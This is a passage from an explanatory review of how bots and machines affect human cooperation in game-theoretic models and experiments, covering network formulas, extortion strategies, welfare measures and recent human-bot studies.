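If a fifth of the population are bots and g is 0.14, a difference of just over 0.56 is enough. A platform that can recognize cooperative conduct therefore has little reason to penalize everybody. Doing so could also lead people to retaliate against the bots, a possibility that He and colleagues note but leave out of their simulations.

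### Idle machines that keep people apart

Bots with a β of 0, which do nothing except occupy a place, also raised cooperation in the lattice simulations. Fu and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. In their model, each player has k neighbours, and machines occupy a randomly chosen share z of the places. People play a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the *donation game*, in which a cooperator gives up c to give a neighbour a larger benefit b. People occasionally copy a human neighbour and are somewhat more likely to copy one who earns more.

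Without machines, people cooperate more than half the time in the long run only if b/c is greater than k. Idle machines lower that requirement to

b/c > 1 + (k − 1)(1 − z).

The more places the machines occupy, the fewer people each person deals with. Defectors then have fewer cooperators nearby to exploit, and groups of cooperators persist more easily.

Fu and colleagues compare idle machines with machines that they call tit-for-tat-like. These reward a cooperator with the payoff of mutual cooperation, b − c, and leave a defector with nothing. (Unlike real tit-for-tat, they respond to what a person is doing now.) The smallest share of machines that lifts cooperation above one half is

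idle machines: z = (k × c/b − 1) / ((k − 1) × c/b)

tit-for-tat-like machines: z = (k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1).

In a network where everyone has four neighbours, cooperation without machines needs a benefit 4 times its cost. If the benefit is only 3.5 times the cost, idle machines make up the difference once they occupy about 17 per cent of the places. Tit-for-tat-like machines need to occupy only about 5 per cent.

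In simulations of 800-player networks, adding machines raised cooperation only until they held between 40 and 50 per cent of the places. For a network of this size, the formula gives a human cooperation rate of 42 per cent without machines. The rate peaks at about 56 per cent with idle machines and 78 per cent with tit-for-tat-like ones, then falls back toward one half as more machines are added. It falls because people learn by comparing neighbours, and a person whose only human neighbour is a defector will copy that neighbour, however little the defector earns. When machines fill most of the network, cooperation therefore has fewer paths to spread through.

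Idle machines also leave people with fewer partners, as third-party bots do. From no machines to the peak, the human cooperation rate rises by about 14 percentage points, but the average person loses nearly half their partners. According to the formula, people's earnings fall by roughly 30 per cent.

All of these results assume *weak selection*, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy. The thresholds mark where cooperation passes 50 per cent, which doesn't mean that it takes over. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that weak selection may not hold in realistic situations. In He and colleagues' lattice simulations, idle bots helped cooperation even though people followed payoffs closely, which offers some support beyond weak selection. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which large language models controlled the machines, and again found both a minimum and an optimal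 number of machines.

### How extortion works

A machine that plays the same person repeatedly can do something more direct. It can make cooperation the person's best choice and keep most of the proceeds. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can enforce the relation

(own payoff − P) = χ × (other's payoff − P)

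on average over a long game, whatever the other player does. The number χ is the *extortion factor*. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three points above the payoff of mutual defection for every point that the other player gains.

The machine needs to remember only the last round. Press and Dyson use payoffs of 5 for T, 3 for R, 1 for P and 0 for S. The table shows one rule that enforces a factor of 3.

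| Last round | Machine's points | Person's points | (Machine's points − 1) − 3 × (person's points − 1) | Machine's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the machine cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the person cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column measures how far each outcome departs from the 3-to-1 split. The rule starts the machine's chance of cooperating at 1 if it has just cooperated and at 0 if it has just defected, then changes that chance by one twenty-sixth of the departure. Over a long game the machine's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or keep falling, so these changes must average zero. The departures must therefore average zero too, however the person plays.

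If the person always defects, both sides get 1 point a round. Since the two payoffs rise together, the person earns the most by always cooperating. The machine then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the person gets about 1.91 points a round and the machine 3.73, whereas each would get 3 under mutual cooperation. A higher factor gives the machine more but leaves the person less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows without limit, the person's best score approaches 1, the same as under mutual defection. A factor of 1 gives an equal split, as in tit-for-tat.

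Press and Dyson compare extortion to an ultimatum, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. A person who thinks the machine might change its rule has a reason to hold out for a better split, but if the rule is fixed, holding out only costs the person money. Machines therefore have an advantage over human extortioners, because a designer can fix a machine's rule in advance and let people learn that they can't change it.

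### How people respond to extortion

In theory, then, an extortionate machine should get full cooperation from anyone who cares only about their own earnings. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 students in Germany. Each played 60 rounds against a program without being told whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Some programs were extortionate. Others were *generous*, meaning they forgave some defections and never earned more than the person on average. Both types made full cooperation the person's most profitable choice, and the financial incentives to cooperate were similar.

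The students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 per cent against generous ones. Extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who played extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those who played generous ones.

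Against the more extortionate program, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as a form of punishment, and more than half of the participants reported that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Appearing friendly doesn't seem to help an extortioner. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (De Melo and Terada, 2020), 321 people played 20 rounds against scripted players with animated faces, whom they believed to be other participants. Cooperative expressions, such as joy after mutual cooperation, led people to cooperate more with generous players but made no difference with extortionate ones.

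These participants did not know that they faced a machine, and the games were short. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied both factors with 256 students in China. They used the more extreme extortionate and generous programs from the German experiment, ran games of 60 or 500 rounds, and told only some participants that the opponent was a computer program. In the long games where people knew this, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In the other three conditions extortion did no better than generosity, and it did worse when people didn't know they faced a program.

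Longer games and knowing that the partner was a program probably both mattered, for different reasons. People need time to learn a rule based on probabilities, and in the long games with a known program, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. People may also demand less fairness from a program than from a person. If so, telling them that a partner is a machine could make them easier to extort.

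Even here, extortion was no better than generosity at raising cooperation. Over the 500 rounds, people cooperated 68 per cent of the time with the extortionate program and 65 per cent with the generous one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they earned much less against extortion. The payoff relations that the two programs enforce imply that people averaged about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one. An owner who cares only about revenue would choose the extortionate program, but someone who wants people to cooperate has no reason to prefer it.

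Experiments in which people play each other suggest that extortion pays when one player has power over the other. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1 cents. When the player with this power did not extort, both players earned 22.1 cents. Partners of extortioners cooperated in 59 per cent of rounds, compared with 52 per cent for other partners, but this difference was not statistically significant. A dominant platform that can drop a seller or a driver at will has similar power.

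A visible record can help an extortioner too. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports on a trust game in which only one of the two players gains by defecting against a cooperator. That player can extort by cooperating just often enough to keep the other's trust and defecting otherwise. When partners could see how often the player had cooperated, 34 per cent of these players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The share was 59 per cent when players set a frequency in advance and a computer carried it out, which is close to what a designer does. When partners could see only the player's last move, none did. Publishing a machine's overall rate of cooperation might therefore make extortion easier, because people can see that they still gain by cooperating.

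Rewards for beating others also encourage extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), some players could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of their partner. Cooperation was 55 per cent without the bonus and 35 per cent with it. Many of the players who won the bonus had extorted their partners, and kept doing so when their partners retaliated. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than generous players did. A company that judges its machines by whether they outperform rivals, instead of by what they earn, could create the same incentive.

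Extortion can also emerge when no designer intends it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained programs to account for their partners' learning. Against simpler learners, which adjusted only to their own rewards, these programs found strategies close to those of Press and Dyson. When they met one another, they moved toward cooperation. Machines with a fixed extortionate rule could not make that change. The rule in the table never cooperates after mutual defection, so two machines that follow it will defect for the rest of the game once both have defected.

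## Are people better off when machines raise cooperation?

Third-party bots and extortionate programs can leave people with lower earnings even when cooperation is high. The same may be true of the catalyst effect. Guo and colleagues report how many people cooperate in their model, but not how much people earn. The payoff figures below for their three games are calculations from their formulas, not results they published.

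### What people earn in the three games

As before, q is the chance that the next player a person meets will cooperate. The human payoff is the average of what cooperators and defectors earn at q, weighted by how many people make each move. The same formulas give a machine's earnings, because it meets the same mixture of players.

The table uses the payoffs from the earlier examples, with R = 1 and P = 0. In the model, people adjust their behaviour by replicator dynamics until it settles. In the stag hunt, nearly everyone defects at the start.

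| Game | Machines per 100 people | Their disposition | Human cooperation rate | Human payoff | Machine's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | None | – | 71% | 0.857 | – |
| Snowdrift | 40 | Always defect | 100% | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Snowdrift | 400 | Always defect | 100% | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| Snowdrift | 400 | Always cooperate | 0% | 0.960 | 0.900 |
| Stag hunt | None | – | 0% | 0 | – |
| Stag hunt | 100 | Always defect | 0% | 0 | 0 |
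| Stag hunt | 100 | Always cooperate | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | – | 0% | 0 | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | Always defect | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | Always cooperate | 0% | 0.650 | 0.400 |

In the snowdrift game, the catalyst effect brings people no gain. Cooperators earn 0.5 + 0.5q and defectors earn 1.2q, so at the tipping point of 0.714 both earn 0.857. As long as some people cooperate and others defect, they adjust until q returns to that point, as shown earlier.

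With 40 defecting machines per 100 people, two people who meet always cooperate and earn 1 each, up from an average of 0.857. But two encounters in seven are with a machine, and a person who gives way to a machine earns only 0.5. This loss exactly cancels the gain, so people's average earnings stay at 0.857. A study that recorded only encounters between people would find higher cooperation and higher earnings, but would miss the lower earnings from encounters with machines.

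With 400 defecting machines per 100 people, the human payoff has fallen by 30 per cent, although all the people still cooperate. With 250 cooperating machines per 100 people, human cooperation has fallen to zero, but the human payoff is still 0.857. The payoff then rises with each cooperating machine added. Above 500 machines per 100 people, it exceeds 1, which is what people would get if there were no machines and everybody cooperated. Such ratios are extreme for a road, but they show that ranking machines by human cooperation can give the opposite order to ranking them by human payoff.

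The long-run figures also leave out what happens while people adjust. When 40 defecting machines per 100 people arrive, the human payoff drops from 0.857 to 0.714 before anyone changes their behaviour, and it recovers only as people learn to give way. The same number of cooperating machines first raises the payoff to 0.914, but the gain disappears as more people push on. If people learn slowly, these temporary effects could matter more than the equilibrium, and they favour cooperating machines.

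The same holds for other payoffs. In the snowdrift game that Karpus and colleagues gave their participants, people would earn 40 points on average at equilibrium. Adding up to 150 defecting machines per 100 people would leave that average unchanged, although a population of people who all cooperated would average 70.

The stag hunt is the favourable case because cooperation and earnings rise together. When nearly everyone defects, people earn about nothing. Adding 100 cooperating machines per 100 people raises the human payoff to 0.3 before anyone changes their behaviour, because a defector earns 0.6 from a cooperator. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, so people switch until all of them cooperate and earn 1. The machines' owners also gain.

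Even in the stag hunt, people can become worse off without their cooperation rate changing. Suppose everyone cooperates, and then one defecting machine is added for each person. Cooperating is still the better choice, so the human cooperation rate stays at 100 per cent, but the human payoff falls from 1 to 0.4.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the human cooperation rate doesn't reflect how much people gain from cooperating machines. Adding one such machine per person leaves all the people defecting, as before, but raises their average payoff from 0 to 0.65, because half of the players they meet now cooperate and a defector earns 1.3 from each of those encounters.

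### Imperfect imitation and recognizable machines

The snowdrift result assumes that people fully make up for the machines' defections, but under pairwise imitation they make up for only part of them. The next table gives the human payoff with 40 machines per 100 people, using the equilibria calculated earlier for different strengths of imitation, K.

| Snowdrift game | Replicator dynamics | K = 100 | K = 10 | K = 1 |
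|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Machines always defect | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Machines always cooperate | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Cooperation and payoff conflict most clearly in the K = 10 column, where defecting machines raise human cooperation from 71 to 79 per cent, which counts as a catalyst effect, but cut the human payoff by about 11 per cent. Cooperating machines slightly lower human cooperation, to 69 per cent, but raise the payoff by about 5 per cent. A designer who chose by the cooperation rate would therefore pick the machine that makes people worse off. At K = 1, cooperating machines are better on both measures.

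The gap widens further when people can tell which players are machines. With 40 machines that always defect per 100 people, the human cooperation rate rises to about 80 per cent, as calculated earlier, but the human payoff falls from 0.857 to 0.755. When the machines always cooperate, people defect against them, so human cooperation drops to 51 per cent while the human payoff rises to 0.955.

### When cooperation costs more than it is worth

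The same gap between cooperation and welfare appears in models without machines, where someone pays to make people cooperate. Han, Duong and Perc compared peer incentives, where players pay to reward or punish one another, with incentives from an institution. They found that the policy that produced the most cooperation often did not produce the highest social welfare. They argue that people who design such mechanisms should make welfare their main objective.

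A short calculation shows where the money goes. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* analyses the donation game, where each cooperator adds the benefit minus the cost, b − c, to the total. Suppose an institution spends θ on each cooperator, of which the cooperator receives aθ. If a is less than 1, some of the money is lost on the way, and each cooperator adds only

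b − c − (1 − a)θ.

In a large population, a reward makes cooperation worthwhile only if aθ is at least c. The smallest reward that works is c/a, and with it each cooperator adds b − c/a to social welfare. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, ran simulations with a benefit b of 1.2 and a cost c of 0.6. With those values, a cooperator adds 0.6 if the whole reward arrives, 0.4 if three quarters of it does, and nothing if half does. In the last case, the institution can get everyone to cooperate, but society is no better off than if everyone had defected.

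Punishment costs the institution nothing if everybody cooperates. Otherwise, the institution spends θ on each defector, who loses âθ, so each punished defector reduces total welfare by (1 + â)θ. If each unit spent takes one unit from the defector, the institution has to spend 0.6 per defector for punishment to work in this example. Each remaining defector then reduces welfare by 1.2, twice what a cooperator adds, so total welfare is positive only if more than two thirds of people cooperate.

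An institution that punishes defectors stops punishing when there are none left, but a machine that always defects keeps defecting even when all the people cooperate. The human payoff in the snowdrift game therefore keeps falling as designers add defecting machines past the point of full cooperation.

How far the two goals diverge depends on a, the payoff people receive per unit spent. In the well-mixed simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, the reward that maximized welfare also maximized cooperation when a was 1 and people responded strongly enough to payoffs. When a was below 1, the best reward for welfare differed from the cheapest one. When a was above 1, welfare kept rising with spending even after cooperation was secure, so the cooperation rate could not be used to decide when to stop spending.

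Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a lattice. In some settings that kept cooperation at around 90 per cent or more, a larger reward per cooperator produced higher welfare than the reward with the lowest total cost. So people could be better off in a population that was not fully cooperative. They call cooperation frequency a proxy target and recommend that designers of multi-agent systems optimize welfare directly.

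Whether reward or punishment works better also depends on what is measured. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models an institution that can support ordinary cooperators, cooperators who reward others, and cooperators who punish. Supporting the punishers was the most effective way to keep cooperation above a threshold, but it destroyed more value than it created. Supporting the rewarders destroyed less value per unit of enforcement. Subsidizing ordinary cooperators did not improve welfare, because defectors exploited them. Designers of cooperating machines may face the same problem, although the model's subsidized cooperators, unlike a machine with a fixed disposition, can turn into defectors.

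*Cooperation versus social welfare* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), a review of a much wider set of mechanisms, attributes the mismatch between cooperation and welfare to costs that models of cooperation tend to leave out. The hybrid-population model also leaves out a cost, because it treats machines as free to build and run. In the snowdrift game, 40 defecting machines per 100 people bring people no gain, so any cost would make people poorer if the public paid for the machines.

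### Whose earnings count

The human payoffs so far leave out what machines earn. That is reasonable if nobody receives those earnings, but outside the laboratory someone usually does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating machine that meets a person loses 0.2 while the person gains 1.3, so the machine's owner subsidizes the person. The machine in the table earns 0.4 on average only because half of its encounters are with other cooperating machines. The owner and the person together still earn 1.1 from their encounter, compared with nothing if the machine had defected, so the cooperating machine raises the total as well as the human payoff.

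In the snowdrift game, when one side cooperates and the other defects, their combined payoff is the same whichever of them is the machine. Which one cooperates therefore matters only if the people who meet the machine count for more than its owner, for instance because a unit of money is worth more to them. Whether a designer may shift the burden of cooperating onto those people is a moral question that cannot be settled by comparing totals.

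One way to decide whose payoffs to count is to include the people a machine acts for. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study *delegation games*, where each person hands the decision over to a machine. They measure success by the people's average payoff and treat the machines' own payoffs separately. In their opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coastal road worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both take the coastal road, each loses 2.

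Suppose the passengers want exactly what their cars are programmed to want. Each car then does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different routes, the passengers would get 4 on average. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large even when every machine serves its own principal perfectly. So loyal machines don't guarantee high human welfare, even when every machine's earnings go to a person whose welfare counts.

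Ownership also affects which machines are likely to exist. With 400 always-defecting machines per 100 people in the snowdrift game, each machine earns 0.24, but a single machine that switched to cooperating would earn 0.60. Independent owners would therefore gain by switching, and if enough did, q would rise back to 0.714. A single company that owned all the machines might keep them defecting for some purpose outside the game. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models typically treat machines as independent, although machines may coordinate on behalf of companies or interest groups with competing aims. They suggest models with several levels, in which owners interact as well as machines.

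Participants in experiments on cooperation with machines are rarely told who gets the machine's earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, examined the instructions of 160 such studies. In 132 of them, participants learned nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. In 14 they read that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. In the other nine, the money went to a person, who was the programmer in two studies and someone uninvolved in seven.

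This limits what we can learn about welfare from such experiments. If nobody receives a machine's earnings, a participant who exploits it harms no one and raises the total that people take home. A participant who gives up money to benefit the machine leaves people as a group poorer, so high cooperation with it would be a sign of waste. If a person receives the machine's earnings, cooperating with it could benefit everyone.

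People share more with a machine when they know its earnings go to a person. Von Schenk and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, most of whom chose between ways of dividing money with a partner. About 30 per cent shared with another person. About 24 per cent shared with a machine whose earnings went to a person, 13 per cent when the machine kept the earnings and 9 per cent when nobody got them. When participants had no information about who got the earnings, 14 per cent shared.

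Participants who had no information also tended to believe what suited them. When asked afterwards where the money went, 42 per cent of them said nobody received it, compared with 18 per cent of people who only read the instructions and had no money at stake. A company that hides who profits from its machines may therefore encourage people to treat the machines selfishly. Disclosure could raise cooperation, but the extra money would go to the company, and people who share with the machine would take home less.

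### When the cooperation rate is a fair measure

In a population of people alone, the average payoff when a share ρ of them cooperate is

ρ²R + ρ(1 − ρ)(S + T) + (1 − ρ)²P.

In all three example games, average earnings rise steadily as ρ goes from 0 to 1, so the cooperation rate is a good proxy for welfare, provided that raising it costs little. The condition 2R > T + S guarantees that the last few people to start cooperating still add to the total. When this condition fails, as on the single-lane road where only one car needs to yield, average earnings peak before everybody cooperates.

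The rate is also informative when the machines stay the same and something else changes, such as a rule or a display that leads people to cooperate more with each other. It misleads when the machines' behavior changes. A rise may then mean only that people are making up for machines that treat them worse, and a fall may mean that people no longer need to give way so often.

The cooperation people receive is a better guide for comparing machines than the cooperation people give. This is q in the hybrid model. Cooperators and defectors both earn more as q rises in all three games, and under replicator dynamics people end up making whichever move earns more, so the human payoff at any stable outcome is higher when q is higher. A platform or a road authority could estimate q by recording how often people's partners, human or machine, cooperate. It would still have to account separately for the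 cost of the machines and their owners' earnings.

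## Do real people cooperate more when machines defect?

The catalyst effect is so far a prediction of Guo and colleagues' model. Four recent experiments with people each test part of it, but none places defecting machines among people who play a snowdrift game with one another.

### Games where it can pay to cooperate when others defect

Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, used the payoffs closest to the model's. Each of their 1,997 participants in the United Kingdom played 11 rounds against 20 bots. Against a cooperating bot, a person earned 6 points by cooperating and 10 by defecting. Against a defecting bot, the person earned 4 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. These payoffs have the same order as in a snowdrift game, with a tipping point of 0.5. Verginer and colleagues call it a *minority game* because the move that fewer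 players choose earns more.

The bots followed a script in which 10 per cent of them cooperated in the first round, half in the sixth and 90 per cent in the last. Someone who cared only about points would have cooperated for the first five rounds, been indifferent in the sixth and defected after that.

People cooperated more when more bots defected, but not by much. When most bots defected, people cooperated a little over two thirds of the time. When half the bots cooperated, 63.9 per cent of people did, and when 90 per cent of the bots cooperated, 51.7 per cent of people still did. In that last case, defectors earned 9 points on average and cooperators 5.8, so about half the participants gave up an average of 3.2 points by cooperating. Risk aversion does not seem to explain this, because Verginer and colleagues found that people who were more willing to take risks were, if anything, slightly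 more cooperative.

Once most bots cooperated, half the participants cooperated less, which was the way to maximise their payoff, 20 per cent did not change, and 30 per cent cooperated more. Verginer and colleagues interpret this last group as *herding*, or following the majority even when it lowers their payoff. Chance probably inflates the figure, because they compared each person's choices in five early rounds and five late ones and classified people by any difference. Someone who tossed a coin every round would have a 38 per cent chance of being classed as a herder, and someone with a 90 per cent probability of cooperating in every round, regardless of the bots, would have a 27 per cent chance.

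A more serious problem is that the bots cooperated more in later rounds. People usually cooperate less as a repeated game goes on, so the decline in participants' cooperation might have happened whatever the bots did. A second group that met the same bots in reverse order would have separated the two explanations. Verginer and colleagues also deliberately made the payoffs hard to work out by presenting the game as a prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for cooperators. They acknowledge that some participants may have misunderstood it.

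Even if the bots caused the whole decline, the response was weak. In the regression, human cooperation falls by about 2.6 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the bots' cooperation. (The article calls the regression logistic, but its coefficients match the observed rates only if they are read as changes in percentage points.) Suppose people in a mixed population responded the same way. About 61 per cent would cooperate without machines and about 65 per cent with 40 always-defecting machines per 100 people, whereas replicator dynamics predicts a rise from 50 to 70 per cent for these payoffs. The human payoff would fall from about 5.6 points to 4.8, because people would make up for only a small part of the machines' defections.

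A rating game offers more direct evidence that people can behave better when machines behave worse. In *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments*, Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2026) had groups of five search a table of 225 cells for high hidden values. ("Stigmergic" influence works through traces that people leave in a shared environment.) In each of 20 rounds, every player opened three cells, added the cells' values to a personal score and gave each cell zero to five stars. Colours on the table then showed everyone where the stars had gone.

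The top scorer in each group of five earned €20, the runner-up €15 and the others €10, so honest ratings could help a rival win a better prize. Cooperators gave good cells more stars than bad ones, and defectors did the opposite. Neutral players gave ratings that had little to do with a cell's value. In nine of the ten conditions, each participant played with four bots but believed the bots were people.

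More people rated deceptively when more of the bots rated honestly, and people turned toward honest or neutral ratings when most bots deceived. Bassanetti and colleagues suggest that they did so to leave some reliable information for themselves. A star marks a cell for the player who gives it as well as for rivals, which helps that player most when nobody else's stars are useful. In this respect the game resembles a snowdrift game.

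People still did much worse among deceptive bots. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, they averaged 0.31 with four defecting bots and 0.56 with four cooperating ones. Deceptive bots also weren't necessary to make people honest, since the share of honest raters was largest among people playing with bots optimized for the group's score. Those bots gave stars only to cells worth more than 50 and kept returning to the best ones, and people playing with them averaged 0.48.

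Bassanetti and colleagues looked for cues that could explain these differences. Across the ten conditions, people tended to be more honest when the stars pointed to valuable cells and when they were spread over many cells. Deceptive bots made the stars a less reliable guide to value but spread them over more cells. If this analysis is right, people may have been reacting partly to the spread of the stars, and a designer could not count on the same reaction in other settings.

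The samples were small, with 115 people across the nine bot conditions and 10 to 20 in each. Another 70 people played in all-human groups, but they did so in a different laboratory eight months later and were younger on average. Their results also fit the pattern poorly, because they scored about as well as people with three deceptive bots and one honest one but deceived about as often as people with four honest bots.

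### Games where defecting always pays

A defecting machine can't make contributing to a public good more profitable, so any effect on people must come through norms, imitation or resentment. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested this in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, with 236 people in groups of three people and one bot.

Each member received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the four members, so a contributed token returned 0.375 to its giver. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Participants saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

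The bot's behaviour made little difference to how much people contributed. Contributions followed much the same path in every condition, starting at 40 to 50 tokens and gradually falling to between 30 and 40. In the main regression, people grouped with a free-riding bot contributed 1.10 tokens more than people grouped with one that always contributed (95 per cent confidence interval −4.54 to 6.73), so there could be a small effect in either direction.

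That estimate is less informative than it looks. The regression controls for what the other members contributed in the previous round, and a free-rider would discourage people mainly through those contributions. It also treats participants as independent, although the three people in a group were reacting to one another, so the interval is probably too narrow. The unadjusted averages are more reassuring because they were close together, with groups that had a free-riding bot falling between the other two kinds of group.

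Mutzner and colleagues also found in a formal test that contributions were equivalent to within 5 tokens whether bots were labelled as human or as AI. This result does not establish that free-riding and contributing bots have the same effect.

People's earnings, by contrast, depended heavily on how much the bot contributed. If each person contributes 40 tokens, each ends a round with 142.5 tokens when the bot contributes everything and 105 when it contributes nothing.

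People responded more strongly when they had only one partner and could see every move it made. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 people in total in the United States. Participants first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner, which the instructions described as either a bot or another participant. The partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat.

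Always-defecting partners lowered cooperation in both experiments. In the first, the odds of cooperating (the ratio of cooperative choices to defections) were 44 per cent lower overall than with a random partner, and the gap widened over the rounds. In the second, there was no clear difference at the start, but one appeared by the second round and persisted.

People kept cooperating longer with a defecting partner if they believed it was a bot. By round seven of the first experiment, they cooperated more with an always-defecting bot than with a supposed person who behaved identically. Harrell and Traeger suggest that participants may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or that they tolerated behavior from it that they would not accept from a person. Defecting bots did not produce more cooperation than random ones.

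### What people carry over to the next person

A machine that defects may also affect people who never meet it. After the ten rounds with a scripted partner, Harrell and Traeger paired each participant with a new partner, nearly always a real person, for ten more rounds. Participants who had faced an always-defecting partner started out as cooperative as those who had faced a random one, but they cooperated less from round three onward in the first experiment and from round four onward in the second.

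How participants were paired affected the size of this drop. In the first experiment, both members of a new pair had been through the same condition, so two people with the same bad experience could discourage each other. The second experiment paired people regardless of condition, and the drop was smaller but still present. Whether the earlier defector had been a bot or a supposed person made no detectable difference in either experiment.

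People were also more likely to cooperate with a new person after a partner who played tit-for-tat or always cooperated than after one who played randomly. After tit-for-tat, the odds of cooperating were 3.1 times as high as after random play in the first experiment and 1.9 times as high in the second. After constant cooperation, they were 1.9 and 1.6 times as high. In the second experiment, these benefits faded by round five for tit-for-tat and by round three for constant cooperation. The harm from a defecting partner took a few rounds to appear and then lasted.

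Knowing that their first partner was a bot made people less likely to cooperate with the next person, whatever the bot had done. Their odds of cooperating were 52 per cent lower in the first experiment and 26 per cent lower in the second than those of people who thought their first partner was human. If 60 per cent of people would otherwise cooperate, these figures correspond to cooperation rates of roughly 42 and 53 per cent.

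Suspicion could explain part of the first result, because people who had just played a bot were more likely to doubt that their new partner was real. But the effect remained in the second experiment, where these people were no more suspicious than anyone else. Harrell and Traeger attribute some of the effect to empathy. People who expected to play a bot reported less empathy toward that partner, and adjusting for this reduced the later gap in the odds from 26 to 18 per cent.

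The baseline in these comparisons is a partner who chose at random, and no group skipped the first ten rounds, so the experiments cannot show how people would have behaved without any earlier partner. The analysis also controls for each participant's own conduct in the first phase, which the scripted partner had already influenced, so it may miss part of what people carried over.

Mutzner and colleagues also looked for carry-over by having participants play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma after the public goods game, supposedly with a member of their group. Neither the bot's label nor its behavior made a systematic difference. However, with about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The free-rider may also have made little impression because nobody could identify it.

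People may cooperate less with one another when they know that others might use AI, even if no machine makes a move. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, had groups of four people play a one-shot public goods game with 20 tokens each. Participants who could not use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average when they knew that nobody else could use it, and 7.39, or 22 per cent less, when they knew that others in their group might use it.

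The same participants then played a *weakest-link game*, a group version of the stag hunt in which everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. Effort was 12.62 hours out of 20 when nobody could use AI and 10.4 when others might, which is 18 per cent less. (The paper's own figures, 29 and 21 per cent, are percentages of the lower number.) Participants also felt more distant from group members who might use AI, and expected lower contributions and less effort. The share of people willing to match what others gave hardly changed.

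The hybrid-population model leaves out such effects because it assumes that knowing machines are involved doesn't change how people behave. If that knowledge makes people expect less of one another, a defecting machine would have to make up for the resulting loss of cooperation before it could produce a net increase.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious explanation for the different results is the game people played. In the minority game and the rating game, a person can gain by cooperating when others don't, and people cooperated more when more bots defected. In the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, they contributed about the same or cooperated less. This pattern matches the direction of the model's predictions, but the experiments differ in many other ways, so the match is only suggestive.

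Payoffs can also explain why people stopped cooperating with always-defecting partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nothing a person does will change such a partner, so someone who learns this has good reason to stop cooperating, even without having formed a bad habit. The drop in cooperation with the next person is harder to explain by payoffs, because that person had nothing to do with the old partner. Lower expectations of other people, or a weaker sense of what is normal, would explain it better.

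How people respond to a machine depends partly on whether they can see what it does. In the public goods experiment, two other people's contributions made the bot's harder to make out, and Mutzner and colleagues think this is why neither its label nor its strategy mattered much. In the prisoner's dilemma, people saw a single partner defect every time. In the minority game, they saw what share of the bots had cooperated in the previous round, which they need to know for the catalyst effect to occur.

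The other is whether people know they are dealing with a machine. People often cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, and Harrell and Traeger found this "machine penalty" in both of their experiments. But when Verginer and colleagues told half their participants that the other players were bots, cooperation changed by only about one percentage point, even though those participants took in the information and formed different beliefs about how their opponents chose. This may be because people can feel for a single partner but not for any one player in a crowd of 20.

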